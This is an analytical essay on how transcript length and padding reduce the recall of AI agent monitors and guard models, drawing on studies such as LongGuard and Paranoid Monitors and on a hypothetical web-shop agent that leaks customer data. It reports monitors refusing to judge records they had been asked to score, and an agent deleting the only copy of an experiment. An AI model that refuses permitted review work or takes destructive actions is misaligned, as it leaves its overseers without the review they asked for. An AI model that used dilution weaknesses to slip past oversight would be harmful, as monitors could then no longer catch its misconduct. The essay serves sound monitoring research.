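| 100,000 | 3% | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14.9 |

Each tenfold increase in irrelevant text raises the score the relevant token needs by 2.3. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same rule, that the relevant token's advantage has to grow with the logarithm of the length. It adds that irrelevant tokens' scores vary, so a longer text is more likely to contain some that score fairly high by chance.

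This calculation describes pure dilution. If the number of relevant tokens grew in proportion to *n*, the fraction would be the same at any length.

Real models may not follow it. They have many attention heads, each of which computes its own scores and fractions, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads differ too much for a single length correction to suit them all. A head that gave the relevant token a score of 14 would still put 92% of its attention on that token, even among 100,000 irrelevant ones.

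An effect like the calculated one occurs in at least one trained model. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search a collection of documents in its input for the one that answers a question. When the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and the model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

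To test whether dilution was responsible, the researchers trained a version whose attention scores grow with the logarithm of the number of documents. It chose correctly about 17% of the time with the large collection, still far below 95.8%. Attention doesn't explain all of the remaining loss, though. A conventional search method that scores each document separately also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%, because a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one. Extra text can therefore hurt a monitor just by adding more passages that it could confuse with the incriminating one.

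### Padding compared with repetition

In August 2026, *LongGuard* tried to separate the effect of dilution from that of absolute length on 13 safety classifiers, or guards, with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The needles were harmful requests and responses from 17 public test sets. In the main set, the researchers placed each needle at one of five positions among Wikipedia passages, in a text of 256 to 32,768 words. They first removed every passage that any of several guards flagged as unsafe.

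The control set repeated the needle, without padding, until the text reached the same length. This kept the harmful share at 100% as the text grew.

| | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle among neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Needle repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

On the simplest reading, length accounts for 18 of the 51 points lost with padding, and dilution accounts for the other 33, or about two-thirds. *LongGuard* accordingly names dilution as the main cause. Length looks more important when the increases in miss rate are compared as ratios. Repetition alone more than doubled the miss rate, from 14.6% to 32.5%, while padding roughly tripled it, from 24.0% to 74.9%.

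The averages also cover very different guards. These are some of the recall figures with padding:

| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |

Only three guards did better than WildGuard on the shortest texts, but it did almost worst on the longest. Part of this drop has little to do with overlooking the needle, because WildGuard gave no readable verdict on about 40% of the longest texts and *LongGuard* counts these as errors. The longest texts run to roughly 44,000 tokens, more than the 32,000-token window of the Mistral model on which WildGuard is built, so absolute length probably contributed. But WildGuard was already missing 86% of the needles at 4,096 words, well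 within its window.

Some guards also became less likely to flag any text, whether harmful or innocent. In its strict setting, Qwen3Guard-Stream's recall fell from 85% to 18% and its false positive rate from 21.5% to 4.8%. By the bell-curve calculation applied earlier to *Classifier Context Rot*, this general drop in flagging alone would have lowered recall to about 56%. The rest of the fall means the guard also became worse at telling harmful texts from innocent ones.

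### From attention to the verdict

*LongGuard* then measured how much attention in six of the guards went to the needle, to the padding, and to everything else, such as the instructions. It took these measurements at the point where a guard produces its verdict. As padded texts grew from 256 words to 32,768, attention to the needle fell by a factor of 3 to 5 and attention to the padding rose. When the needle was repeated, attention to it increased instead.

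A 3- to 5-fold fall is mild for a text that grew 128-fold. In the toy calculation, a hundredfold increase in irrelevant text cuts attention to the relevant token about 25-fold. The guards evidently offset much of the dilution, but not enough to keep their recall from falling.

A guard flags a text if its margin, the guard's internal score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", is above zero. Margins shrank for all six guards when harmful texts were padded, and for several guards many of these texts' margins fell below zero. Margins did not generally decline with repetition.

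It is unclear why recall still fell by 18 points with repetition across all 13 guards. Much of this loss may have come from guards outside the six, such as WildGuard, whose problems included exceeding its context window and giving unreadable answers.

Attention, margin and recall also fell together. Across 48 combinations of guard and length, each pair of these measures was still correlated after adjusting for length, with coefficients from 0.56 to 0.83. *LongGuard* treats this as consistent with dilution but not as proof of it, since something else could drive all three.

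Two interventions come closer to testing the cause. In one, the researchers took padded texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words and hid part of each from the guard.

| What the guard could see | Texts flagged |
|---|---|
| The whole text | 47.8% |
| Only the needle | 70.2% |
| An equal amount of random padding, without the needle | 24.0% |

The last row shows that shortening a text does not by itself make the guards flag it more often. They still flagged nearly a quarter of texts in which the harmful passage was hidden, so some of the 47.8% may be correct by luck. The gain from showing only the needle could come from less dilution or from shorter text, because hiding the padding both raises the needle's share and reduces the amount of visible text, as cutting a snippet out of a session does.

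In the other intervention, the researchers left the text unchanged and multiplied the attention to the needle in the 5% of attention heads that most consistently favoured it. Recall rose by 1.5 points with a factor of two, 3.8 with four and 6.4 with eight. The same change in randomly chosen heads slightly lowered recall. Because the length stayed the same, this is better evidence that weak attention to the needle causes misses. The effect is modest, though, and even the largest gain was less than a third of the 22-point gain from hiding all the padding. Some of the difference may be due to the remaining heads, which the intervention did not change and which carried between about half and three-quarters of the attention to the needle.

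### What repetition fails to hold constant

The repeated texts don't test length alone, because longer texts also contain more evidence. A 100-word needle appears more than 300 times in a text of 32,768 words, and the guard has to notice only one copy. The division into 33 points for dilution and 18 for length therefore depends on a false assumption.

Repeating the needle also puts copies at every position, including those where it is easier to detect. In *LongGuard*'s padded texts of 16,384 words, recall for harmful requests was 31 points higher when the needle was at either end than when it was in between, although the length and the share of incriminating text were the same.

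Both advantages would hide some of the harm from length, so 18 points may be too low for a single needle. But a guard might also fail because a passage repeated hundreds of times is unusual, which would make 18 points too high. The experiment can't show which error is larger.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, isolated length more directly. They put the facts needed to solve a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, then masked all the filler in between so that the model could not attend to it. The model could use only the text it would have had in a short input, with no filler to dilute the facts, but the facts and the question were further apart.

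With 30,000 masked tokens in between, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still lost between 8 and 50 percentage points on arithmetic, general knowledge and coding tasks. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list dropped from 97% to 47%. Du and colleagues link these losses to training, in which some distances between tokens occur much more often than others. The masking itself may have caused some of the loss, since Llama lost 50 points on coding with masked filler but only 19 with visible blank space.

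They also found that a model can find a fact and still fail to use it. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, yet its accuracy at answering them fell by 24%. By analogy, a monitor might be able to quote the web-shop agent's upload command and still fail to connect it with the rule against sending data out.

The document-picking model of Gollapudi and colleagues restarts its numbering of token positions for each document, so adding documents never puts the right one further from the question. Its failure at 10,000 documents therefore can't come from unfamiliar distances. Since competing text can't explain the failures in the masking experiment, unfamiliar distances and competing text can each do serious harm on their own, at least in small models.

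Larger models seem less sensitive to distance alone. When Du and colleagues inserted 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any of the four tasks. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 and improved on one task. The blanks were visible to the models but contained almost nothing that could be confused with the facts.

A third approach keeps the padding fixed and changes the length of the relevant text, or needle. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, placed answers to biomedical questions among about 20,000 tokens of related documents. The small needle was a sentence stating the answer, and the large one added the database query and the results behind it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 77% with the small needle to 98% with the large one, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 48% to 73%. Without the other documents, both models scored at least 96% with either needle.

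The total length barely changed, so it cannot explain these gains. But the large needle also repeats the answer in another form. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the needle's size from its share. This difficulty is general because, at a fixed length, the share can rise only with longer or more needles, which usually give the model more evidence.

### Varying share, length, position and explicitness

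*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, October 2025) avoids part of this difficulty by testing which sentences a model identifies as harmful, instead of whether it detects any harmful text at all. Ghorbanpour and Fraser mixed hateful, offensive or toxic social media posts with harmless ones in a numbered list and asked Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to return the numbers of the harmful posts. Recall is the share of harmful posts found, so a model that finds one and misses the rest gets only partial credit.

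One study varied the harmful share of a list from 5% to 50% and its length from 600 to 6,000 tokens, with 128 random lists for each setting. Recall rose with the harmful share when length was fixed, and fell with length when the share was fixed. In a separate test, adding harmless posts while keeping the number of harmful ones constant lowered both recall and precision. Qwen and Mistral showed similar patterns at up to 30,000 tokens.

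Share and length thus each had an effect when the other was held fixed. The length effect is harder to interpret, because a longer list with the same harmful share also contains more harmful posts, and the model has to write a longer answer. A monitor that only answers "true" or "false" doesn't have to write more when its input is longer.

The models' combined score for harmful and harmless posts peaked when about 25% of the content was harmful. As the share rose further, they found more of the harmful posts but also mislabelled more of the harmless ones.

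In long lists, the models picked more of the wrong posts, but the number they marked stayed close to the true number of harmful ones. When they judged the same posts one at a time, they caught most of the harmful ones but flagged far too many harmless ones.

In lists of 1,500 tokens with a 25% harmful share, the models also generally did best when the harmful posts were in the first third and worst when they were in the last, although Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two of the three datasets. The models found explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse. Length doesn't explain all of that difference, since Qwen caught 89% of explicit hate speech and 69% of implied hate speech when judging single posts.

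The smallest share of incriminating text in these tests was 5%, ten times the leak's share of the web-shop session. The study therefore shows the direction of the effect, but its figures can't be extrapolated to one bad step among 200.

### How far this applies to agent monitors

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows that dilution depends on how a monitor combines evidence. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on short requests and on requests embedded in software code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

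A simple probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. A similar probe that took the highest running average missed 11% of the short attacks and 2% of the long ones, but it raised many more false alarms on long innocent prompts. Gemini's activity still contained the signal in the long prompts, but averaging over the whole text had diluted it.

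The same tests included ordinary Gemini models that read the prompt and gave a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 6.1% of the long ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did slightly better on the long ones. The smaller Flash Lite missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones. Extreme length and a tiny harmful share therefore do not necessarily make a capable model miss more attacks.

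These attacks were easier to find than a harmful act in an agent's session. The harmful request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code, and a request for help with an attack looks quite different from the code around it. The two sets also used different requests. In *Classifier Context Rot*, where newer and stronger models did lose recall, the harmful commands were among thousands of ordinary ones.

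*LongGuard* tests small guard models, and its needles are harmful text rather than agent actions. Recall also fell with other kinds of filler, but the paper used only encyclopedia text to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. The two-thirds figure is therefore a poor guide to how dilution and length affect a frontier model reading a coding session.

For some decisions, it hardly matters whether the cause is length or the small share of incriminating text. Checking a text in chunks, one of *LongGuard*'s remedies, both shortens the input and raises that share. The distinction matters more when a tester plants several harmful acts in each long session to save money. This raises the share of incriminating text and gives the monitor several chances to detect something, so the test will probably overstate recall for sessions like the web-shop one, where the agent misbehaves once.

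## Innocent long transcripts that score as suspicious

Length can also make a monitor flag an agent that did nothing wrong. Suppose the web-shop agent never leaks the customer file. It still opens many files and contacts outside services over 200 steps, and each step is another chance for something to look odd. If innocent sessions score higher as they get longer, a threshold chosen on short records will produce too many false alarms on long ones.

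*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, reports that monitors could give innocent records higher suspicion scores than misbehaving ones once the records exceeded 30,000 tokens. But the way the researchers lengthened the records makes it hard to tell whether length was responsible.

### The bank-transfer test

The records come from a SHADE-Arena task in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes each of her friends and pays them. These records are normally 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues inserted extra searches through emails and files into innocent runs. The resulting records fall into six length bands, the shortest under 10,000 tokens and the longest over 50,000.

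Each misbehaving trajectory contains one of four violations: the agent pays an address other than the one the user gave, pays the wrong person for a named role, splits a prohibited transfer into smaller ones, or uses a budget the user ruled out. The violation comes at the beginning, middle or end, with 20 trajectories for each combination of length and position. Each misbehaving trajectory has an innocent counterpart without the violation.

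Seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.5, read the whole record and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 5. They saw the agent's tool calls and the results, but not its hidden reasoning. The paper's main measure is the suspicion gap:

suspicion gap = mean score of misbehaving records − mean score of their innocent partners

Sonnet 4.5 separated the two kinds of record reasonably well at shorter lengths, but its gap was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. The gap shrank most sharply for wrong addresses and split payments, because it was small at every length for the other two violations.

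If the true gap is zero, the measured gap will be negative about half the time by chance. If a band has 60 records of each kind and scores typically vary by a point, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.18. A slightly negative gap is therefore good evidence that the monitor can't distinguish the two kinds of record, but weak evidence that it scores innocent ones as more suspicious.

The paper attributes the collapse to overload, where a model that can't keep track of 50,000 tokens defaults to high suspicion or refuses to judge, but its data also allow other explanations.

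### What the added text may have done

*Paranoid Monitors* reports what share of each record is inserted events. These are the shares below and above 30,000 tokens and in the longest band, next to the results for Sonnet 4.5.

| Violation | Added text, 20,000–30,000 tokens | Added text, 30,000–40,000 tokens | Added text, over 50,000 tokens | Suspicion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong address | 10% | 47% | 58% | Falls sharply |
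| Wrong person | 2% | 47% | 53% | Small throughout |
| Split payment | 8% | 9% | 6% | Falls sharply |
| Forbidden budget | 36% | 48% | 53% | Small throughout |

For wrong addresses and wrong people, the share of inserted material jumps at 30,000 tokens, the same length at which the paper says the trouble starts. Wrong-person records just below that length are almost unaltered runs, while nearly half of the material in those just above it is inserted searches. Based on the midpoint of each length band, the amount of original material falls from about 24,000 tokens to 19,000. The paper is therefore comparing short natural records with long artificial ones.

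The added searches may look suspicious in themselves, because they don't help with paying friends. The monitor's prompt is inconsistent about such behaviour. Under its opening instructions, looking at available information is never suspicious, even if it seems irrelevant. But the scorecard assigns a 3 to gathering more information than the task needs, and a 4 to gathering it for no apparent purpose. A monitor that followed the scorecard would give an innocent record full of pointless searches a 3 or a 4. If the misbehaving partner also got a 4, the gap would nearly disappear even though the monitor hadn't lost track of anything.

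Human reviewers checked a sample of the records and confirmed that the additions had not changed which ones were safe. This supports the labels, but an innocent record can still look aimless.

The split-payment records are the best evidence that length itself matters. The gap fell even though inserted events make up no more than about 10% of these records in any band. Unfortunately, monitors often refused to judge this violation.

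The forbidden-budget records can't show whether added text is the cause, because their gap was small from the start. The share of added text in these records rises gradually, from 13% in the shortest band to 53% in the longest, so if added text were the cause, a larger initial gap should have shrunk gradually too.

### Refusals to judge

Haiku 4.5 refused to judge 100% of the split-payment records up to 40,000 tokens, 80% of those between 40,000 and 50,000, and 87% of the longer ones. According to Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, monitors often mistook the request to evaluate the record for a request to help with money laundering. Refusals were slightly less common on longer records, whereas overload would have made them more common.

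A refusal has no score, so researchers have to assign one or leave the record out. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* assigns refusals a 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. *Paranoid Monitors* does not state how it treats refusals by the ordinary monitor.

How a refusal is scored can determine the result. Suppose a monitor refuses every misbehaving record and gives the innocent ones an average score of 2. The gap between the two averages is 3 if a refusal counts as 5, 1 if it counts as 3, and −1 if it counts as 1. If the monitor refuses every record of both kinds, the gap is zero under all three rules. A company using such a monitor would also have to decide whether a refusal should trigger a review. With Haiku 4.5, ignoring refusals would let most split payments through at any transcript length.

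### What ROC-AUC and the suspicion gap can miss

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues prefer the suspicion gap because they consider the more common measure, ROC-AUC, insufficient for long records. ROC-AUC is the area under the curve that plots a monitor's recall against its false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen misbehaving record scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The SHADE-Arena paper reports 0.87 for its best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the benchmark's original records.

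The scores below are invented to test the claim. Each row has four innocent and four misbehaving records, and the monitor flags any record that scores 3 or more.

| | Innocent | Misbehaving | ROC-AUC | Suspicion gap | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short records | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Long, all scores one point higher | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
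| Long, scores squeezed together | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Long, innocent records score higher | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0.31 | −0.5 | 75% | 100% |

When every score rises by a point, ROC-AUC stays at 1, but half the innocent records become false alarms. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues are right that ROC-AUC can hide this problem. The suspicion gap hides it too, because both means rise by the same amount.

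When innocent records outscore misbehaving ones, as the paper claims can happen, ROC-AUC does reveal the failure. It drops to 0.31, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The two measures disagree when the scores move closer together but keep their order. The gap halves, but a threshold of 4 would still separate the records perfectly. The gap can therefore shrink because the monitor uses less of the scale, even if it distinguishes the records just as well.

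Pooling the short records with the long ones that score a point higher lowers ROC-AUC slightly, to 0.97, because some long innocent records now tie with short misbehaving ones. This drop is a sign of the problem but greatly understates it. Calculating the false positive rate at a fixed threshold separately for each length shows the problem directly.

Even when transcript length doesn't change, a monitor with a high ROC-AUC can perform poorly at a strict threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes an agent monitor with a ROC-AUC of 0.957 that caught only 64% of misbehaviour at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.879 that would have raised about 12 false alerts for every true one if attackers had hijacked 2% of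 sessions.

### Moving a threshold from short records to long ones

Google DeepMind's tests of probes and prompted Gemini models provide the best measurements of how well a threshold works at a new length. Kramár and colleagues chose the probes' thresholds using only short prompts, then tested each detector on innocent prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. They made these long prompts by adding code repositories to ordinary coding requests.

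| Detector | False positives, short prompts | False positives, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that adds up 20 peak scores | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Probe that takes the highest average over a few tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Probe that averages over the whole text | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The probe that uses peak scores caught every long attack, but it also flagged four-fifths of innocent prompts, so its detection rate means little. The highest of a million token scores will usually exceed the highest of a thousand, even if no token is harmful.

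The same thing happens when a monitor scores steps separately and raises an alarm if any one of them looks bad. If each innocent step has a false positive rate of α and the errors are independent, *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) gives the rate for a record of *K* steps as:

1 − (1 − α)^*K*

With α at 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm is 1% for a 10-step record, 18% for the 200-step web-shop session, and 63% for a 1,000-step session. To keep the web-shop rate at 1%, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one step in 20,000. Steps in the same session resemble each other, so false alarms will tend to cluster in some sessions, and the true rates should be lower than these figures.

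Averaging has the opposite effect, because chance variation evens out over a long text. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested Binoculars, a detector of AI-written text, and found that a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts flagged 29.4% of human texts one-twentieth as long. The average score of a text that short varies about 4.5 times as much (the square root of 20), so many more innocent texts are flagged by chance. By the same reasoning, if an agent monitor averages its step scores and its threshold was set on short records, it would tend to raise fewer false alarms on long ones, but it would also miss more misbehaviour.

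A language model that reads a whole session and gives it one score might behave like either kind of detector. If it bases the score on the worst thing it finds, long innocent sessions will tend to score higher. If it judges the session's general character, one bad step will count for less. The two Gemini models kept their false positive rates under 1%, which suggests that neither effect is inevitable. But they were judging whether someone was asking for help with a cyberattack, which is a fairly clear question.

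If length only shifts the scores, a company can fix the problem by setting a separate threshold for each length. To do this, it needs innocent sessions of each length that resemble its real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of the innocent prompts in a curated collection. One detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, then flagged 12% to 27% of innocent prompts from real users, depending on the model it was protecting. A company that sets its thresholds using innocent records padded with random searches could likewise flag more innocent sessions than it intended.

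No threshold can separate innocent records from misbehaving ones if both get the same scores. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of agent safety monitor and dataset. Between 39% and 58% of the alarms concerned safe trajectories, and their scores were mixed in with those of the true alarms, so a stricter threshold would have removed both kinds. If the suspicion gap above 50,000 tokens is near zero because the scores overlap like this, setting thresholds by length won't fix the problem.

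### Why guard models err in the other direction

The guard models in *LongGuard* mostly lost recall as texts grew longer, without raising more false alarms. In 11 of the 15 configurations tested, the false positive rate was lower at 32,768 words than at 256, by an average of 8 percentage points. The other four gave unreadable answers to between 6.5% and 40% of the longest texts. These answers count as errors, so much of the apparent rise in those configurations' false positive rates came from formatting failures.

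The kind of padding could explain much of the contrast with *Paranoid Monitors*. *LongGuard*'s main test used encyclopedia articles, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found that such text makes guards more lenient. The researchers added Wikipedia passages to harmful and harmless requests and recorded when five guards changed their verdicts. The changes were towards "safe" in 72% of cases for harmful requests and two-thirds of cases for harmless ones. One passage caused many of the changes and further passages added few, so content probably mattered more than length.

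The extra searches in *Paranoid Monitors* also differ from an encyclopedia article because they are part of the agent's behaviour, which the monitor is judging. The monitor's instructions treat aimless behaviour as a warning sign. Guards check only whether a text contains harmful material, and a harmless article is no reason to flag the text.

Padding with agent activity can make monitors more suspicious, but in *Classifier Context Rot*, monitors missed more harmful acts when the padding was coding sessions. Those sessions had tasks of their own, so the added activity had a visible purpose. Martin and Roger had also tuned their prompts to limit false positives, whereas Yang, Muhamed and colleagues had not. Either difference could explain the opposite results, and neither team tested the other's padding or prompt.

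## What a snippet leaves out when the evidence is spread over many steps

To catch the web-shop leak in the full session, a monitor has to find step 140 among 200 steps and recognise that sending customer records outside the company breaks the rules. A researcher who extracts step 140 as a snippet has already found the relevant step, so the snippet tests only whether the monitor recognises the violation.

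Suppose a monitor judges 95% of leaks correctly when it looks at the right step, but finds that step in only 40% of full sessions. Its recall on snippets is 95%. On full sessions it is:

0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, or 38%

Suppose a monitor finds the evidence in 40% of leaking sessions and, when it does, judges it correctly 95% of the time. Its recall on full sessions is then 38%, assuming it never flags a leaking session for an unrelated reason. Raising judging accuracy to 100% would add two points to recall, while raising the finding rate to 60% would add 19. A snippet test would show only the improvement in judging.

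The faults a model finds also depend on which part of the run its prompt directs it to check. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and used a 14-billion-parameter model as the judge. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. When prompted to check each step, the model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. When it saw the same steps but was asked only about the reply, the difference between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69. Some of that drop may come from the model correctly answering the narrower question, but a monitor given that question would still miss those faults.

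### Naming the first mistake in a long run

A monitor's ability to find a mistake is easier to measure if the monitor has to say which step went wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested this on real runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run. A step counted as a mistake only if it was a decision that the agent acted on, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any solution. Six models then read each run and gave the number of the step they identified as the first mistake, or −1 if they found none.

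| Judge | Exact step, software | Exact step, terminal | Failed software runs flagged | Correct software runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 74% | 54% |

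The last column follows from the precision and recall that Rahman and colleagues report. Every judge named the right step in fewer than a third of the failed runs, but the judges often came close. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the right one in 49% of the software failures.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it, citing a best detection F1 of 70% on software tasks and 88% on terminal tasks. Those scores are only two points higher than a judge would get by flagging every run, because about half of the software runs and three-quarters of the terminal runs had failed. GPT-5.5 flagged 98% of the failed terminal runs, but also about 79% of the correct ones. High recall in this test is therefore weak evidence that a judge noticed what went wrong.

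The results mostly suggest that judges do worse on longer runs, but comparing fields is a poor way to test this. The best judge located the first mistake in 63% of the failed biology runs, which averaged 12 steps, and in 27% of the failed software runs, which averaged 28. But there were only 38 failed biology runs, and their first mistakes typically came within the first few steps, where a guess is more likely to be right. The failed terminal runs averaged 35 steps, yet all six judges did better on them than on the software runs. Rahman and colleagues also report that errors were largest on the longest runs within each field, but they give no figures for this.

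*DeFA* (2026) presents a method for tracing failures in agent runs. On one benchmark, with GLM-5.2 as the underlying model, the method identified the exact step of the failure in 45.8% of runs of 11 to 32 steps and in 17.2% of runs of 33 to 130 steps. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), however, reports no clear relationship between length and accuracy for a small Qwen model on one set of machine-generated failures, although very long runs in a hand-made set were difficult.

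A test must measure how well models find errors and how well they judge steps on the same runs to show whether finding suffers more. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 20 models label every step of 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or wrong, and scored the labels and how often each model identified the first error.

False alarms accumulate over steps, which explains part of any gap between those two scores. To name the first error, a model must also avoid calling any earlier step wrong. A model that labels each step correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, labels all of the first five steps correctly 86% of the time and all of the first 20 correctly 54% of the time. Its accuracy at naming a late error would fall even if it judged late steps as well as early ones.

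### Why locating is stricter than flagging

A monitor that only has to flag a session can succeed without finding the act. If the web-shop agent mentions at step 150 that its upload has finished, the monitor may flag the session because of that remark, even though it missed the act at step 140. An exact-match test would count that as a failure. Recall on full sessions can therefore be much higher than the share of acts a monitor can locate, and the figures for first mistakes are not estimates of recall.

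ATBench shows a similar gap for unsafe behaviour rather than ordinary mistakes. GPT-5.4 flagged 87% of the unsafe records, but when Li and colleagues asked it to choose the source of the risk from eight categories, it was right for only 34% of those records. Three human annotators matched the official label 85% of the time on a sample, so ambiguous categories explain only a small part of the gap.

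Finding an agent's first mistake is also different from finding a harmful action. When Rahman and colleagues had a model search the runs for unsafe actions, it identified 65, mostly destructive operations on files and databases. Human annotators had labelled 54% of those steps as correct, so a judge that located every first mistake could still miss about half of these actions. In one case, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the run still counted as solved.

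The labels are less reliable than an exact-match score implies. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, took 47 failed coding runs and restarted the agent many times from different points in each, measuring how often it went on to succeed. If a step caused the failure, the success rate should drop there. Four judge models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, identified first mistakes using Rahman and colleagues' definition, but the success rate did not drop at 66% of the steps they chose. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at five of the ten chosen steps that Shen and colleagues tested.

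Some of the low scores for locating mistakes may therefore reflect disagreement about which step counts as the mistake. This is less of a problem with a planted leak, because the researcher knows exactly where it is.

### When the snippet is the harder test

A snippet can also make a monitor look worse than it is, because it lacks context. For example, suppose the web-shop agent has permission to send customer addresses to a delivery company, but the user withdraws it at step 100. If the agent sends another batch at step 140, a good monitor that sees only that step will not flag it, and the test will record a miss.

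A monitor can also appear to succeed on a snippet that lacks the evidence. When Mohammadi's judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply, it still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in the four types that left the reply unchanged. The judge would have flagged the clean run just as often, because the text was identical, so its recall measured only its general tendency to flag.

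Li and colleagues built ATBench's delayed-trigger records to test whether monitors can connect distant steps. Each record has two episodes. In the first, the agent obtains something it can use later, such as a permission or a tool result. In the second, the risk comes from that earlier material, not from anything new. Each scenario can have an unsafe version, in which the agent acts on the material, and a safe one, in which it refuses, checks first or otherwise neutralises the risk.

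This design puts the cause of the danger far from the act, but it does not require a monitor to remember the cause. The two versions share the setup and diverge at the late step, so a monitor could often tell them apart by whether the agent refused or checked there. GPT-5.4's 96% recall on these records could therefore come from connecting the two steps or from reading the late step alone. A stricter test would keep step 140 identical and change only step 100, so that the permission still held in one version and had lapsed in the other.

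Some guard models are prompted in a way that keeps them from using earlier steps properly, even when they are given the whole session. With its standard prompt, Llama Guard is asked to judge only the last message. Llama Guard 4 flagged 10% of the delayed-trigger records, compared with 33.5% of all unsafe records in the same analysis.

### Sparse, delayed and compositional evidence

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence in long records into three patterns. The examples below apply its definitions to the web shop.

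| Pattern | Definition | Example | Effect of cutting out one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | At most three telling passages in a longer innocent record | The agent uploads customer records once in 200 steps | Removes the search |
| Delayed | An early cue matters only through a consequence at least four turns later | The user withdraws a permission at step 100 and the agent uses it at step 140 | Removes the cue |
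| Compositional | No passage is unsafe alone, but the combination is | The agent saves customer records in a shared folder, then later makes the folder public | Leaves no unsafe step to judge |

The padding experiments with a single harmful command covered sparse evidence. A snippet is almost always an easier test than the full trajectory for that pattern. For the other two patterns, a snippet is a fair test only if it includes every relevant step.

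Hong and colleagues propose a detector that is also called TRACE. One part condenses the whole record into 16 learned vectors, and another processes the original record together with those vectors to produce a verdict. Hong and colleagues compared it with MAGE, which keeps notes of limited size during the session and so has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. As the context grew from nothing to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's "safety rate" fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%.

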